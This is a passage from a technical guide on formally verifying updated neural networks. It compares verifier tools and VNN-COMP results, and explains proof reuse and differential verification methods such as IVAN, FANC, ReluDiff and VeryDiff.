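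| PyRAT | Zonotopes with splitting | GPU or CPU | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer | Yes |
| CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | GPU | Fully connected and convolutional; also controllers in a feedback loop | Not claimed in its competition entry |
| NNV | Star sets | Mostly CPU | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph | In its exact mode |
| nnenum | Star sets at several levels of detail | CPU | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones | Yes |
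| Marabou | SMT, developed from Reluplex | CPU | Mainly fully connected and convolutional | Yes |

Completeness guarantees usually assume exact arithmetic, and they don't extend to smooth activations such as the sigmoid, which have no on and off states to split into separate cases. Most of these tools are worth trying on a network with a handful of inputs, but for a large image network the choice narrows to those that combine bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU.

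Licences can also determine which verifier to use. NeuralSAT needs a Gurobi licence, and α,β-CROWN needs one for some problems. CORA and NNV run in MATLAB. PyRAT is closed-source, but its licences are free for academic research.

An engineer should also check which mode a tool ran in, because not every result proves that an update is safe. NNV has an option for large networks that uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, another competition entrant, samples the network and may report that no violation exists without having proved it. Its author describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

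### What the 2026 competition found

The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the main source of comparable results. Its organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks, which are sets of related questions. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each question had a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark usually totalled at most six hours. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportion of that, with no bonus for speed. A benchmark with 12 questions therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

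| Tool | Place | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled, of 3,373 | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
| nnenum | 11 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |

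Marabou did not enter. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Vibecheck settled almost as many questions as the winner and received no penalties.

A penalty does not always mean a false proof, because verifiers are also penalized for missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties. Its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, 86 came from the safeNLP benchmark and the other eight from SoundnessBench, the set with planted counterexamples. The winner's only penalty was also on SoundnessBench.

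A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks because the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance. They accept "proved" unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that nobody refutes scores full points. On a benchmark of 200 questions about small vision transformers, for example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's creators had removed the cases where their attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its extra proofs may be correct, but an engineer should not rely on them without independent confirmation.

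The cersyve benchmark comes closest to the problem of checking an update. It pairs networks from before and after fine-tuning, each meant to certify that a control system stays safe. The condition to be verified covers the whole range of states, not just a small region. Three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

The 2025 edition was smaller, with 16 benchmarks in the main track and seven tools in the final ranking. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won with 2,575 questions settled and no wrong answers. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 settled and five wrong, followed by PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The number of wrong answers depended heavily on how strictly the organisers judged counterexamples. When they also accepted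 ones that came within a millionth of breaking the rule, NNV went from 0 wrong answers to 19, and SobolBox from 55 to 437.

Verifiers have improved considerably on older problems. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove ACAS Xu property 1 on 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, though part of the gain comes from faster hardware. Rechecking every rule after every update is therefore practical for networks of that size. However, teams tune their tools for the competition, so a first run with default settings may do worse. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning.

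### Acting on the result

If the verifier proves the rule, the update passes for that rule. The engineer should store the exact ONNX file, the rule file, the tool's version and its settings together so that somebody else can repeat the run. When an error would have serious consequences, the proof is worth repeating with a second tool that uses a different method, such as PyRAT after α,β-CROWN. A proof certificate that a separate program can check is even stronger evidence.

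If the verifier returns a counterexample, the first step is to confirm it by running the deployed network on that input, using the deployed hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a rule on one machine but not on another because of rounding.

Verifiers can give opposite verdicts on borderline cases. On 50 questions about adaptive cruise control in 2026, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one question must have received both a proof and a counterexample. None of the three tools lost points. The 2026 rules allow such conflicts when the counterexample falls short of violating the safety property by no more than 0.0001. An engineer who gets conflicting verdicts like these should treat the update as failing, since it has at most a negligible safety margin.

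A repair has to fix every input that breaks the rule, so correcting one confirmed counterexample is not enough. For the harmful update, the Reluplex search above found the counterexample (0.9375, 0). Lowering the output weight from 1.6 to 1.59 reduces y there to 1.49, which obeys the rule, but y is still 1.59 at (1, 0), which breaks it. The weight has to fall below 1.5 before the rule holds everywhere. NNV can sometimes compute the complete set of inputs that break a rule, which shows the engineer what a repair must fix. Every repair is also a new update, so the engineer has to check all the rules again, including those that the previous version passed.

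If the verifier times out or answers "unknown", the update has not passed. More time may help, but because the number of cases can double with each extra split, doubling the time limit may achieve little. Changing the method is often better:

- Tighten the bounds, by optimising the slopes of the lines or by using mixed-integer programming for the early layers.
- Split inputs instead of neurons if there are few inputs, or neurons instead of inputs if there are many.
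- Cut the input set into smaller boxes and run them in parallel. The rule holds only if the verifier proves it on every box, but the boxes that fail show where the difficulty lies.
- Try another tool. On a benchmark about the stability of a drone's controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 questions, while PyRAT settled eight.

If none of this works, the engineer can retrain the network with a method designed to make proofs easier, such as one that penalises loose bounds, though this may reduce accuracy. The engineer can also shrink the input set until the proof succeeds, but this changes the rule, and the people who rely on the network need to know which situations the proof no longer covers.

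Until one of these steps produces a proof, it is usually safest to keep the old version in service, provided it satisfies the rule and still suits its environment. If the update was meant to repair a dangerous fault, the engineer may have to restrict or withdraw the system in the meantime.

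## Reusing the old proof

After a small update, a verifier that starts from scratch repeats much of its earlier work, computing the same loose bounds and making many of the same case splits. Several tools save part of the old run and start from there. An engineer has to know exactly what a tool saves, because only some facts about the old network remain true after an update.

### The tree of case splits

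Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, works with verifiers that use branch and bound. It records the old run's case splits as a tree. The root is the original question, and each split divides a question into two smaller ones, one with a chosen neuron on and the other with it off. The leaves are the cases that the verifier settled without splitting again. For each case, the verifier computes a lower bound on the safety margin, and a bound of zero or more proves the rule for that case.

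The simplest way to use the tree is to start the new run at its leaves. IVAN computes a new bound for each leaf from the new weights and splits any leaf whose bound is too loose. If a leaf contains a counterexample, the updated network violates the property.

The old run also shows which splits were worth making. Verifiers choose the next neuron to split using a quick estimate of how much the split will help, and the estimate is often wrong. IVAN measures how much each split really helped, which is the rise in the lower bound (LB) in whichever of the two new cases improved less:

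improvement = min(LB_on − LB_before, LB_off − LB_before)

It averages this over every place where the verifier split that neuron, then adjusts the neuron's score for the new run:

new score = α × estimate + (1 − α) × (average improvement − θ)

Here α sets how much the original estimate still counts, and θ is the improvement below which a split counts as poor.

A better order of splits helps little if the run starts from a tree that already contains the poor ones, so IVAN first prunes the tree by removing each split whose improvement was no more than θ. Removing a split leaves two subtrees for one position. IVAN keeps the subtree from the case whose bound changed less, because that case more closely resembles the problem before the split, and deletes the other.

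### From nine bounding calls to three

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons. The rule is that the output plus 14 is never negative. On the old weights, the first lower bound on this sum is −7, which is too low to prove the rule. The verifier finishes the proof after four splits, with a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves. Each node requires one bounding call, meaning one run of the bound calculation. The updated network has slightly different weights, and a run from scratch builds the same tree.

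| Method on the updated network | Bounding calls | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Start from the old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Start from scratch with the better order | 5 | 2 |
| Start from the pruned tree (full IVAN) | 3 | 0 |

Starting from the old leaves skips the four questions that the verifier had to split in the old run. The first split had helped little, so IVAN removes it and one of the two subtrees below it. Three leaves remain, and the new bounds prove the rule for all of them.

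Pruning matters because skipping the split questions saves less than half the calls. If the new network needs the same tree, with L leaves and 2L − 1 nodes, starting at the leaves saves only the L − 1 calls at the splits.

### Why an outdated tree cannot cause a false proof

The earlier proof for the small network h1 + h2 can be split on whether the second neuron is on. That neuron is either on or off for every input, whatever the weights, so the two cases cover all inputs for every version of the network. The leaves of any tree built from such splits, including a pruned tree, also cover all inputs for every version. Ugare and colleagues prove by induction on the number of splits that the rule holds on the whole input set exactly when it holds in every leaf.

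IVAN then proves each leaf from the new weights, without relying on any old bound or verdict. A poorly chosen tree can slow the proof, but it can't lead IVAN to accept a false rule as long as the bounding method is sound. IVAN is also complete for ReLU networks, because each path through the tree can split a given neuron only once, so the splitting has to end.

The old and new networks must have the same architecture. Quantising a network or setting some weights to zero meets this condition, but removing neurons does not.

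### How far the weights can move

For changes to the output layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove how large an update can be before the old tree might stop working:

δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ × η)

δ is the size of the update, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. LB is the margin that the tree proved for the old network, and C lists the coefficients of the outputs in the rule. η is the greatest length of the output layer's input vector. Within this limit, the tree proves the rule for the new network if and only if it proves the rule for the old one.

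In the small network, y is at most 1 and must stay below 1.5, so LB is 0.5. The rule has a single coefficient of size 1, and the vector (h1, h2) is never longer than 1, so the limit on δ is also 0.5. The harmless update changes the output weights by 0.2 and 0.1, which gives δ = 0.22, so the old tree is certain to work. The harmful update has δ = 0.6, which exceeds the limit. Raising both weights to 1.4 gives δ = 0.57, which also exceeds the limit, but this update is safe because y never exceeds 1.4. When an update exceeds the limit, the verifier therefore has to check the leaves to find out whether it is safe.

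The theorem doesn't cover changes to earlier layers, which quantisation usually involves. For those, only experiments show how well an old tree holds up.

### Measured speedups

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on ACAS Xu networks and on five image classifiers, two for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and three for CIFAR-10 photographs. The updates quantised the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. The geometric mean speedup was 2.4x for the image classifiers and 3.8x for ACAS Xu. The table instead gives the total time from scratch divided by the total time with IVAN.

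| Network | Neurons | 16-bit update | 8-bit update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 9.5x | 3.1x |
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 4.4x | 2.0x |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.1x | 1.7x |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.9x | 1.5x |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 3.2x | 1.3x |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more than rounding to 16, and the gain from reusing the old proof is smaller for every network. Most of the saved time comes from a few hard problems. On one of them, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. For the same network and update, there was little or no gain on 83 problems, but together they took only 16 seconds.

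The benefit disappears when the update is large. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight in the five image classifiers at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as a run from scratch. With changes of 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than typical quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning. Retraining on a lot of new data could easily change the network more than that, so after a big update it is sensible to run a proof from scratch alongside the incremental one.

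These speedups also depend on the verifier used for comparison. For the image classifiers, IVAN was compared with a method that solves linear programs on CPUs, so the results don't show that it would beat a GPU-based verifier such as α,β-CROWN running from scratch.

### Searching first where a violation is likely

When an update breaks the rule, the verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so the order in which it checks the leaves matters. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the old tree to choose that order. Its tool, Olive, ranks cases by how far the old bound fell short and by how deep they are in the tree. Bounds are tighter after more splits, so an apparent violation deeper in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm. One version of Olive always checks the highest-ranked case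 next, while the other also tries lower-ranked ones because the two networks may differ too much for the old ranking to be reliable.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems, using 15 pruned or quantised versions of five networks. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the rule held. This is expected because a proof has to cover every leaf, regardless of the order in which the tool visits them.

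Sometimes the old network violated the safety property and the update is meant to fix the violation. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a solver that starts in the branch where it found the old counterexample. If that branch is now safe, the solver moves on to branches it never explored, and finally to those it had proved safe. In one example, it takes a single step to find a new counterexample with the same neurons on and off as in the old one. The solver would therefore quickly catch a repair that only moves the violation slightly.

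### Keeping the bounds for each layer

For each layer, bound propagation also produces a region that contains every value the layer can output when the network's input is in the input set. Cheng and Yan call these regions state abstractions and label them S₁ to Sₙ. In the old proof, the first layer maps the input set into S₁, the second maps S₁ into S₂, and so on until the outputs satisfy the rule.

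After an update, the verifier tests each link with the new weights. If every link holds, the updated network still obeys the rule. Each test involves only one layer, so the verifier can use a slow, precise method and run the tests in parallel. It can also skip some regions. In a six-layer network, for example, keeping only S₂ and S₄ leaves three tests of two layers each. If a link fails, the verifier can enlarge the region that link leads to and carry it forward through the next layers until it fits inside a later region. The rest of the old chain then applies. In the worst case, the enlarged region never fits, and the verifier has to recheck the whole network.

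Loose bounds in the old proof help because they leave room for change. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof bounded a neuron's value at 12. When they enlarge the input set, interval arithmetic gives a new limit of 12.4, which exceeds the old bound. An exact calculation gives 6.2, so the old proof still applies.

That example keeps the weights fixed, as does Cheng and Yan's use of Lipschitz constants. If a network has Lipschitz constant ℓ, its outputs for two inputs differ by at most ℓ times the distance between the inputs. Suppose ℓ is 100, the outputs for the old input set lie between 1 and 8, and every new input is within 0.02 of that set. The new outputs then lie between −1 and 10, which satisfies a rule that allows outputs from −10 to 10. But ℓ was computed for the old network, and an update can change it, so the old constant can't be used to prove that the new weights are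 safe.

Cheng and Yan tested the reuse of stored regions, but not of Lipschitz constants, on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. They fine-tuned and verified only the layers after the convolutions. When the weights changed, rechecking took between 4% and 38% of the original time. When only the input set grew, it took between 0.2% and 5%. The figures for changed weights include only the slowest of the parallel tests, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

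### Templates that serve many queries

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that enlarges the region at one layer for as long as the verifier can still prove the rule from that layer to the output. The enlarged region is called a template. When the values for a later query fall inside the template, the verifier can stop at that layer.

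In the original small network, one possible template is the box where h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at most 0.4. Inside this box, y is at most 1.4, so the rule holds. A query with x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5 fits inside the template, because h1 is at most 1 and h2 is 0 for these inputs.

The harmless update makes this template invalid because the bound becomes 1.2 × 1 + 1.1 × 0.4 = 1.64, which is too high. Lowering the limit on h2 to 0.2 reduces the bound to 1.42, and the query still fits. After the harmful update, h1 would have to stay below 0.9375 for the template to hold. The query no longer fits, so the verifier has to carry it through to the output, where it breaks the rule.

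FANC makes this kind of adjustment for each new version and proves the adjusted template again on the new weights. Without that second proof, the method would be unsound. The extra computation is worthwhile when many queries can share the template. For example, proving that a small patch anywhere on an image cannot change the label takes a separate query for each patch position.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic compared FANC with DeepZ, an incomplete verifier that uses zonotopes. FANC proved the same properties as DeepZ and was up to 4.1 times as fast on quantised networks (median 1.55) and up to 2.8 times as fast on pruned ones (median 1.48).

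### When templates save time

Das and colleagues give a formula for whether templates are worth using. For a network with L layers and templates at layer k:

speedup = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L)

overhead = λm/r + ηm/(Lν)

There are r queries and m templates, and the match rate ρ is the share of queries that fall inside a template. Building a template takes λ times as long as verifying one query in full. Comparing a query with a template takes time η (unrelated to the η in IVAN's theorem), and processing one layer takes time ν.

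Suppose the network has seven layers, the templates are at layer 2, and the overhead is 5%. Each match saves five sevenths of a run. With a match rate of 60%, the speedup is 1 / (1.05 − 0.43), or about 1.6x. With a match rate of 5%, it is 1 / (1.05 − 0.036), or 0.99x, a slight slowdown. The break-even rate is 7%. Moving the templates to layer 5 usually raises the match rate, but each match then saves only two sevenths of a run, so even a 90% rate gives less than 1.3x. The speedup also depends on the number of queries, because when r is 1, all the time spent building the templates counts against a single query.

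Match rates depend largely on which neurons are unstable. Any neuron that is unstable in a query is also unstable in a template that contains the query's region. Das and colleagues therefore measure jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a chosen fraction of the queries. Suppose ten queries each have 20 unstable neurons in a layer of 200. If the same 20 are unstable every time, 90% of the layer is jointly stable across all ten. If no two queries share an unstable neuron, none of the layer is jointly stable across all ten, and a template that covers them all has 200 unstable neurons, so its bounds would probably be too loose to prove anything.

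In the experiments, joint stability and match rates were usually low in the first layer and higher in later layers. Networks trained to be easy to certify generally had more matches. But high joint stability doesn't guarantee matches. Some CIFAR-10 networks had many jointly stable neurons in their early layers and still matched few queries, because the neurons' ranges varied too much.

Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, estimates the match rate before deciding whether to use templates. It tries one, two or four templates at each candidate layer on 200 sample queries per image, keeps the combinations that the formula predicts will save time, and uses no templates if none will. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier approach, which always places one template at each of two fixed layers. When templates didn't help, the earlier approach slowed verification by 10.1% on average, and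 FastCert slowed it by 1.6%.

In all of these experiments, Das and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed and varied only the query, with up to 75,000 queries per image, so the 1.13x figure is not evidence about updates. The formula still applies after an update if the overhead includes proving the templates again on the new weights.

### Learned conflicts hold for one network only

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) added another kind of reuse to the verifier Marabou. Like NeuralSAT, Marabou now records each combination of neuron states it has ruled out, called a conflict, but it also keeps these conflicts for later queries.

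Elsaleh and colleagues prove that this reuse is sound when the later query refines the earlier one, meaning that both concern the same network and the later query's input set and set of unsafe outputs each lie inside the earlier query's. This holds because any violation of the later query with that combination would also violate the earlier query, where Marabou has already ruled it out.

The argument fails as soon as the weights change. For the original small network, a verifier could record "both on" as a conflict. Suppose an update changes the neurons to

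h1 = ReLU(x1 − 0.2 x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.2 x1)

and leaves the output as h1 + h2. At the input (1,1) both neurons are on and y is 1.6, which breaks the rule. When only one neuron is on, y never exceeds 1. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip the only case that contains violations and report a false proof.

Elsaleh and colleagues therefore keep the network fixed in all their experiments. In one, Marabou searched for the largest change to an MNIST image that leaves its label intact, which takes a series of queries with different limits on the change. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speedup of 1.35x. In another, Marabou divided the input set whenever a query about a spacecraft docking system timed out. Reusing the larger set's conflicts for each part cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92x.

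The second experiment suggests how conflicts could help with an update. If verification of the new network times out and the engineer splits its input set into smaller boxes, the conflicts already learned on that network remain valid for those boxes. The engineer must delete any conflicts learned on the old version before the first run, because they don't remain valid for the new one.

### Reviewing a proof that reuses old work

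| Saved from the old run | Work needed on the new weights | Did the experiments change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Case splits (IVAN, Olive) | Compute new bounds for every leaf that the proof relies on | Yes |
| Regions for each layer | Test every link in the chain | Yes, in some |
| Templates (FANC) | Adjust each template and prove it again | Yes |
| Templates (FastCert) | Prove each template again | No |
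| Lipschitz constant | Compute a new constant | No experiment |
| Learned conflicts (Marabou) | Delete them and learn new ones | No |

A reviewer should ask for evidence that the tool did the work listed in the second column on the exact ONNX file that will be deployed. A log showing only the old verdict and a small weight change isn't enough unless a theorem covers that change.

The reviewer can also test the procedure on a deliberately broken version of the network that has the same architecture and a known counterexample to the safety property. The tool should never produce a proof for this network when given the saved material from the old proof. If it does, it is probably using old results that no longer hold. An unsound tool can still pass this test, so for a high-stakes update it is worth running a verifier from scratch as well, even if that takes all night.

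## Proving that the new version stays close to the old one

An engineer can also check an update by proving a limit on how far the outputs of the old and new networks can differ when both receive the same input. This is called differential verification. If the old network satisfies the rule by a margin larger than that limit, the new network satisfies it too.

### The margin argument

Suppose the rule requires the output to stay below a limit L on every input x in a set X, and m is the old network's margin. The argument is:

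1. f(x) ≤ L − m for every x in X.
2. f′(x) − f(x) < m for every x in X.
3. Therefore f′(x) < L for every x in X.

In the small network L is 1.5, and the old proof showed that y is at most 1, so m is 0.5. The harmless update changes the output from h1 + h2 to 1.2 h1 + 1.1 h2, so it adds 0.2 h1 + 0.1 h2. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.3. The new output is at most 1.3, so the rule holds.

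Bounding the two versions separately gives too loose a bound on their difference. With plain intervals, the old output lies between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.3, so the new output minus the old could be anywhere between −2 and 2.3. The subtraction pairs the lowest old output with the highest new one, as if the two versions had received different inputs.

Plain interval arithmetic also failed when applied to the new network alone. The margin argument succeeds with equally crude arithmetic because the old proof already showed that h1 and h2 are never both large, which was the hard part. The same difference bound also works for any other rule about that output on the same inputs, if the old network satisfies that rule with a large enough margin.

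### How the premises can fail

The first premise needs a numerical margin, but many verifiers return only yes or no. An engineer can get a margin by proving a stricter rule on the old network. For example, if the limit on y is 1.5, a proof that y < 1.1 gives a margin of 0.4.

Rules that compare two scores need twice the margin. If each score can move by up to τ, one may rise while the other falls, so the gap between them can shrink by as much as 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this 2τ margin in the opposite direction, verifying a pruned network to draw conclusions about the original.

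The second premise assumes that both versions receive the same input. If the update also changes how the system scales its sensor readings, the same physical situation gives each version a different input, and the comparison no longer describes the deployed system.

A series of updates can also use up the margin. Three updates that each raise the output by up to 0.2 could raise it by 0.6 in total, which is more than the small network's margin of 0.5. The proof should therefore compare each new version with the last version that has a proven margin, even if there were other versions in between.

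Rounding is another gap. Teuber and colleagues note that no available tool for comparing networks comes with a principled argument that its results hold in floating-point arithmetic, so they left quantised networks out of their experiments.

Failing the margin test doesn't make an update unsafe. Suppose the first neuron changes to ReLU(x1 − 0.5 x2) and the output stays h1 + h2. At (1,1) the output rises from 0 to 0.5, which equals the margin, so the test fails. But the old output there was 0, far below the limit. Cutting the input square into quarters and using a separate margin in each one solves the problem:

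| Quarter | Largest old output | Largest increase | Bound on new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 low, x2 low | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| x1 high, x2 low | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| x1 low, x2 high | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| x1 high, x2 high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Setting both output weights to −100 only lowers the output, so the rule still holds, but most tools would reject this update because they test the absolute difference, regardless of the direction of the change.

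### Carrying differences through the layers

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, introduced the layer-by-layer method. Their tool pairs each neuron in the old network with its counterpart in the new one and bounds the difference between them. For a neuron whose incoming weights change from w to w′, the difference in its sum is

Σ [ w′ × (difference so far) + (w′ − w) × (old value) ]

with one term for each incoming connection, plus any change in the bias. The first part carries forward differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. In the harmless update the hidden neurons are identical, so only the second part remains, and it gives 0.2 h1 + 0.1 h2.

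The difference between the two neurons' sums then passes through the activation function, a ReLU. If both neurons are always on, the difference stays the same, and if both are always off, it becomes zero. ReluDiff distinguishes nine combinations, since each neuron can be always on, always off or unstable, meaning on for some inputs and off for others. Even when both neurons are unstable, sums that differ by d give outputs that differ by something between 0 and d.

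Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an exact copy of itself, so the difference between their outputs was zero everywhere. ReluDiff proved this in under a second. ReluVal, a verifier for single networks, ran for several hours without an answer, and DeepPoly, which is incomplete, could not prove it.

ReluDiff loses precision at unstable neurons, where it often replaces a formula for the difference with a fixed range. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, kept more of the formula. In their example, the difference entering one unstable pair is 0.1(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −2 and 2. ReluDiff records only that the result lies between −0.4 and 0.4. NeuroDiff places it within 0.2 of 0.05(x1 − x2), which halves the uncertainty and preserves the link to the inputs. It also gives some of these differences their own symbols, so that errors can cancel in later layers. The example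 has two hidden layers of two neurons, and the update rounds every weight to a whole number:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, subtracted | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff without the extra symbols | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks whose weights they had reduced from 32 to 16 bits. It proved 745 of 842 closeness properties, while the better of the two single-network verifiers proved 413. It was weakest on the largest network, a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons. There it settled all 100 cases when three pixels could take any value, but only 22 when every pixel could change by three grey levels out of 255.

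On the same classifier, with 27 pixels allowed to vary, NeuroDiff proved 83 of 100 cases, while an improved version of ReluDiff proved none. Paulsen and Wang also tightened the permitted difference from 0.05 to 0.01 on the ACAS Xu networks, whose scores range from −0.5 to 0.5. For the inputs of property 1, NeuroDiff proved the tighter bound on 41 of the 45 networks, compared with 15 for the improved ReluDiff.

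These experiments establish only the second premise. An engineer may know that shortening a network changes each score by less than 0.05. To conclude that the shortened network obeys ACAS Xu property 3, the engineer would also need to prove that the old network's score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.1 above the lowest score.

### Differences as zonotopes

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, computes one zonotope for each version of the network and a third for the difference between the two versions. All three share the unknowns that describe the input.

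On the small network, write x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b, and let c and d be the unknowns that cover the approximation errors of the two hidden neurons. Then

h1 = 0.25 + 0.25a − 0.25b + 0.25c
h2 = 0.25 − 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.25d

and the harmless update adds

0.2 h1 + 0.1 h2 = 0.075 + 0.025a − 0.025b + 0.05c + 0.025d

Every unknown lies between −1 and 1, so the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.2. The upper limit is exact, and it lowers the bound on the new output from 1.3 to 1.2. Subtracting two separately computed zonotopes gives a wider range, −1.05 to 1.2, because each version has its own error unknowns, which can't cancel.

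If the bounds are too loose, VeryDiff cuts the input set in half and tries again. It chooses the cut by estimating how strongly each input affects the outputs, both directly and through unstable neurons. It doesn't split neurons, and Teuber and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

### Which equivalence properties gain

An equivalence property states precisely what it means for two versions to behave alike. Teuber and colleagues study three:

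- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in the set, the outputs differ by less than ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** both versions give the highest score to the same label.
- **δ-Top-1 equivalence:** both versions choose the same label whenever the old version's confidence is at least δ.

The margin argument uses ε-equivalence, which a difference bound proves directly. Top-1 equivalence is harder to prove this way because some inputs lie almost on the boundary between two labels. If the old network scores "stop" only 0.01 higher than "go", a bound that lets each score move by 0.1 can't rule out a change of label. A tighter bound doesn't remove the problem, because other inputs lie even closer to the boundary.

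The third property excludes those inputs. A classifier usually turns its scores z into confidences with the softmax function, which divides e raised to one score by the sum of e raised to every score. If label i has confidence of at least δ, then for every other label j

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9 the lead is at least 2.2. If no score moves by more than 1, the new version's lead is still at least 0.2, so the label can't change. Top-1 equivalence has no such margin because it doesn't require a minimum confidence.

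This inequality is exact for two labels. With more labels, it also admits some inputs with confidence below δ, as low as 69% for five labels and δ = 0.9. VeryDiff then has to prove agreement on more inputs than the property requires, which is sound but can produce false counterexamples.

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with its difference zonotope switched on and off:

| Networks | Property | Proofs with it on | Proofs with it off |
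|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, pruned | ε-equivalence, ε = 0.05 | 150 | 149 |
| Digit classifier, pruned | ε-equivalence, ε = 1 | 352 | 23 |
| Digit classifiers, pruned | Top-1 equivalence | 885 | 895 |
| Particle classifiers, pruned and retrained | δ-Top-1 equivalence | 77 | 73 |
| Rice classifiers, pruned | δ-Top-1 equivalence | 236 | 200 |

Tracking differences helped enormously on the digit classifier, which has 784 inputs. It barely helped on ACAS Xu, where VeryDiff can split the five inputs finely enough without it. For Top-1 equivalence, the extra computation brought no benefit. On the particle classifiers, the difference zonotope helped most at realistic thresholds of δ, such as 0.9 or 0.99, and helped less as δ approached 1.

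### Speed and size

VeryDiff also outperformed α,β-CROWN, which was given each pair of versions merged into one network. On pruned ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved 150 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 121, and VeryDiff's median speedup was 15x. On the pruned digit classifier, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 175. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples there, 110 to 62, which is another reason to run a quick attack before attempting a proof.

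These comparisons ran on a single CPU thread, but α,β-CROWN can also use a GPU. It has since settled all 50 two-version ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition, so a specialised tool may no longer be necessary for networks of that size.

The particle classifiers, designed for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, had at most 160 hidden neurons. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN, with a median speedup of 324x. In one case, it took 300 seconds to prove agreement at 90% confidence for a network that had lost 10% of its neurons and then trained for one more pass over the data. Without the difference zonotope, it had covered only 19% of the input space after ten minutes.

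Of the 1,600 particle queries, 1,427 had counterexamples. Many failures were to be expected, because some of the pruned networks had lost about half their accuracy and some queries set δ as low as 0.5. Even so, a pruned and retrained network may not agree with the old one over a large input region.

Tracking differences helps less as the weights move further apart and as layers are added, since each layer adds approximation error. How much it helps also depends on the type of compression. Li and Li found that quantisation largely preserves which neurons are on, while pruning can make the two versions less alike internally. When worst-case bounds become too loose, *SimCert* (2026) offers a probabilistic comparison, but this can't support the margin argument because it doesn't cover every input.

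### Newer methods

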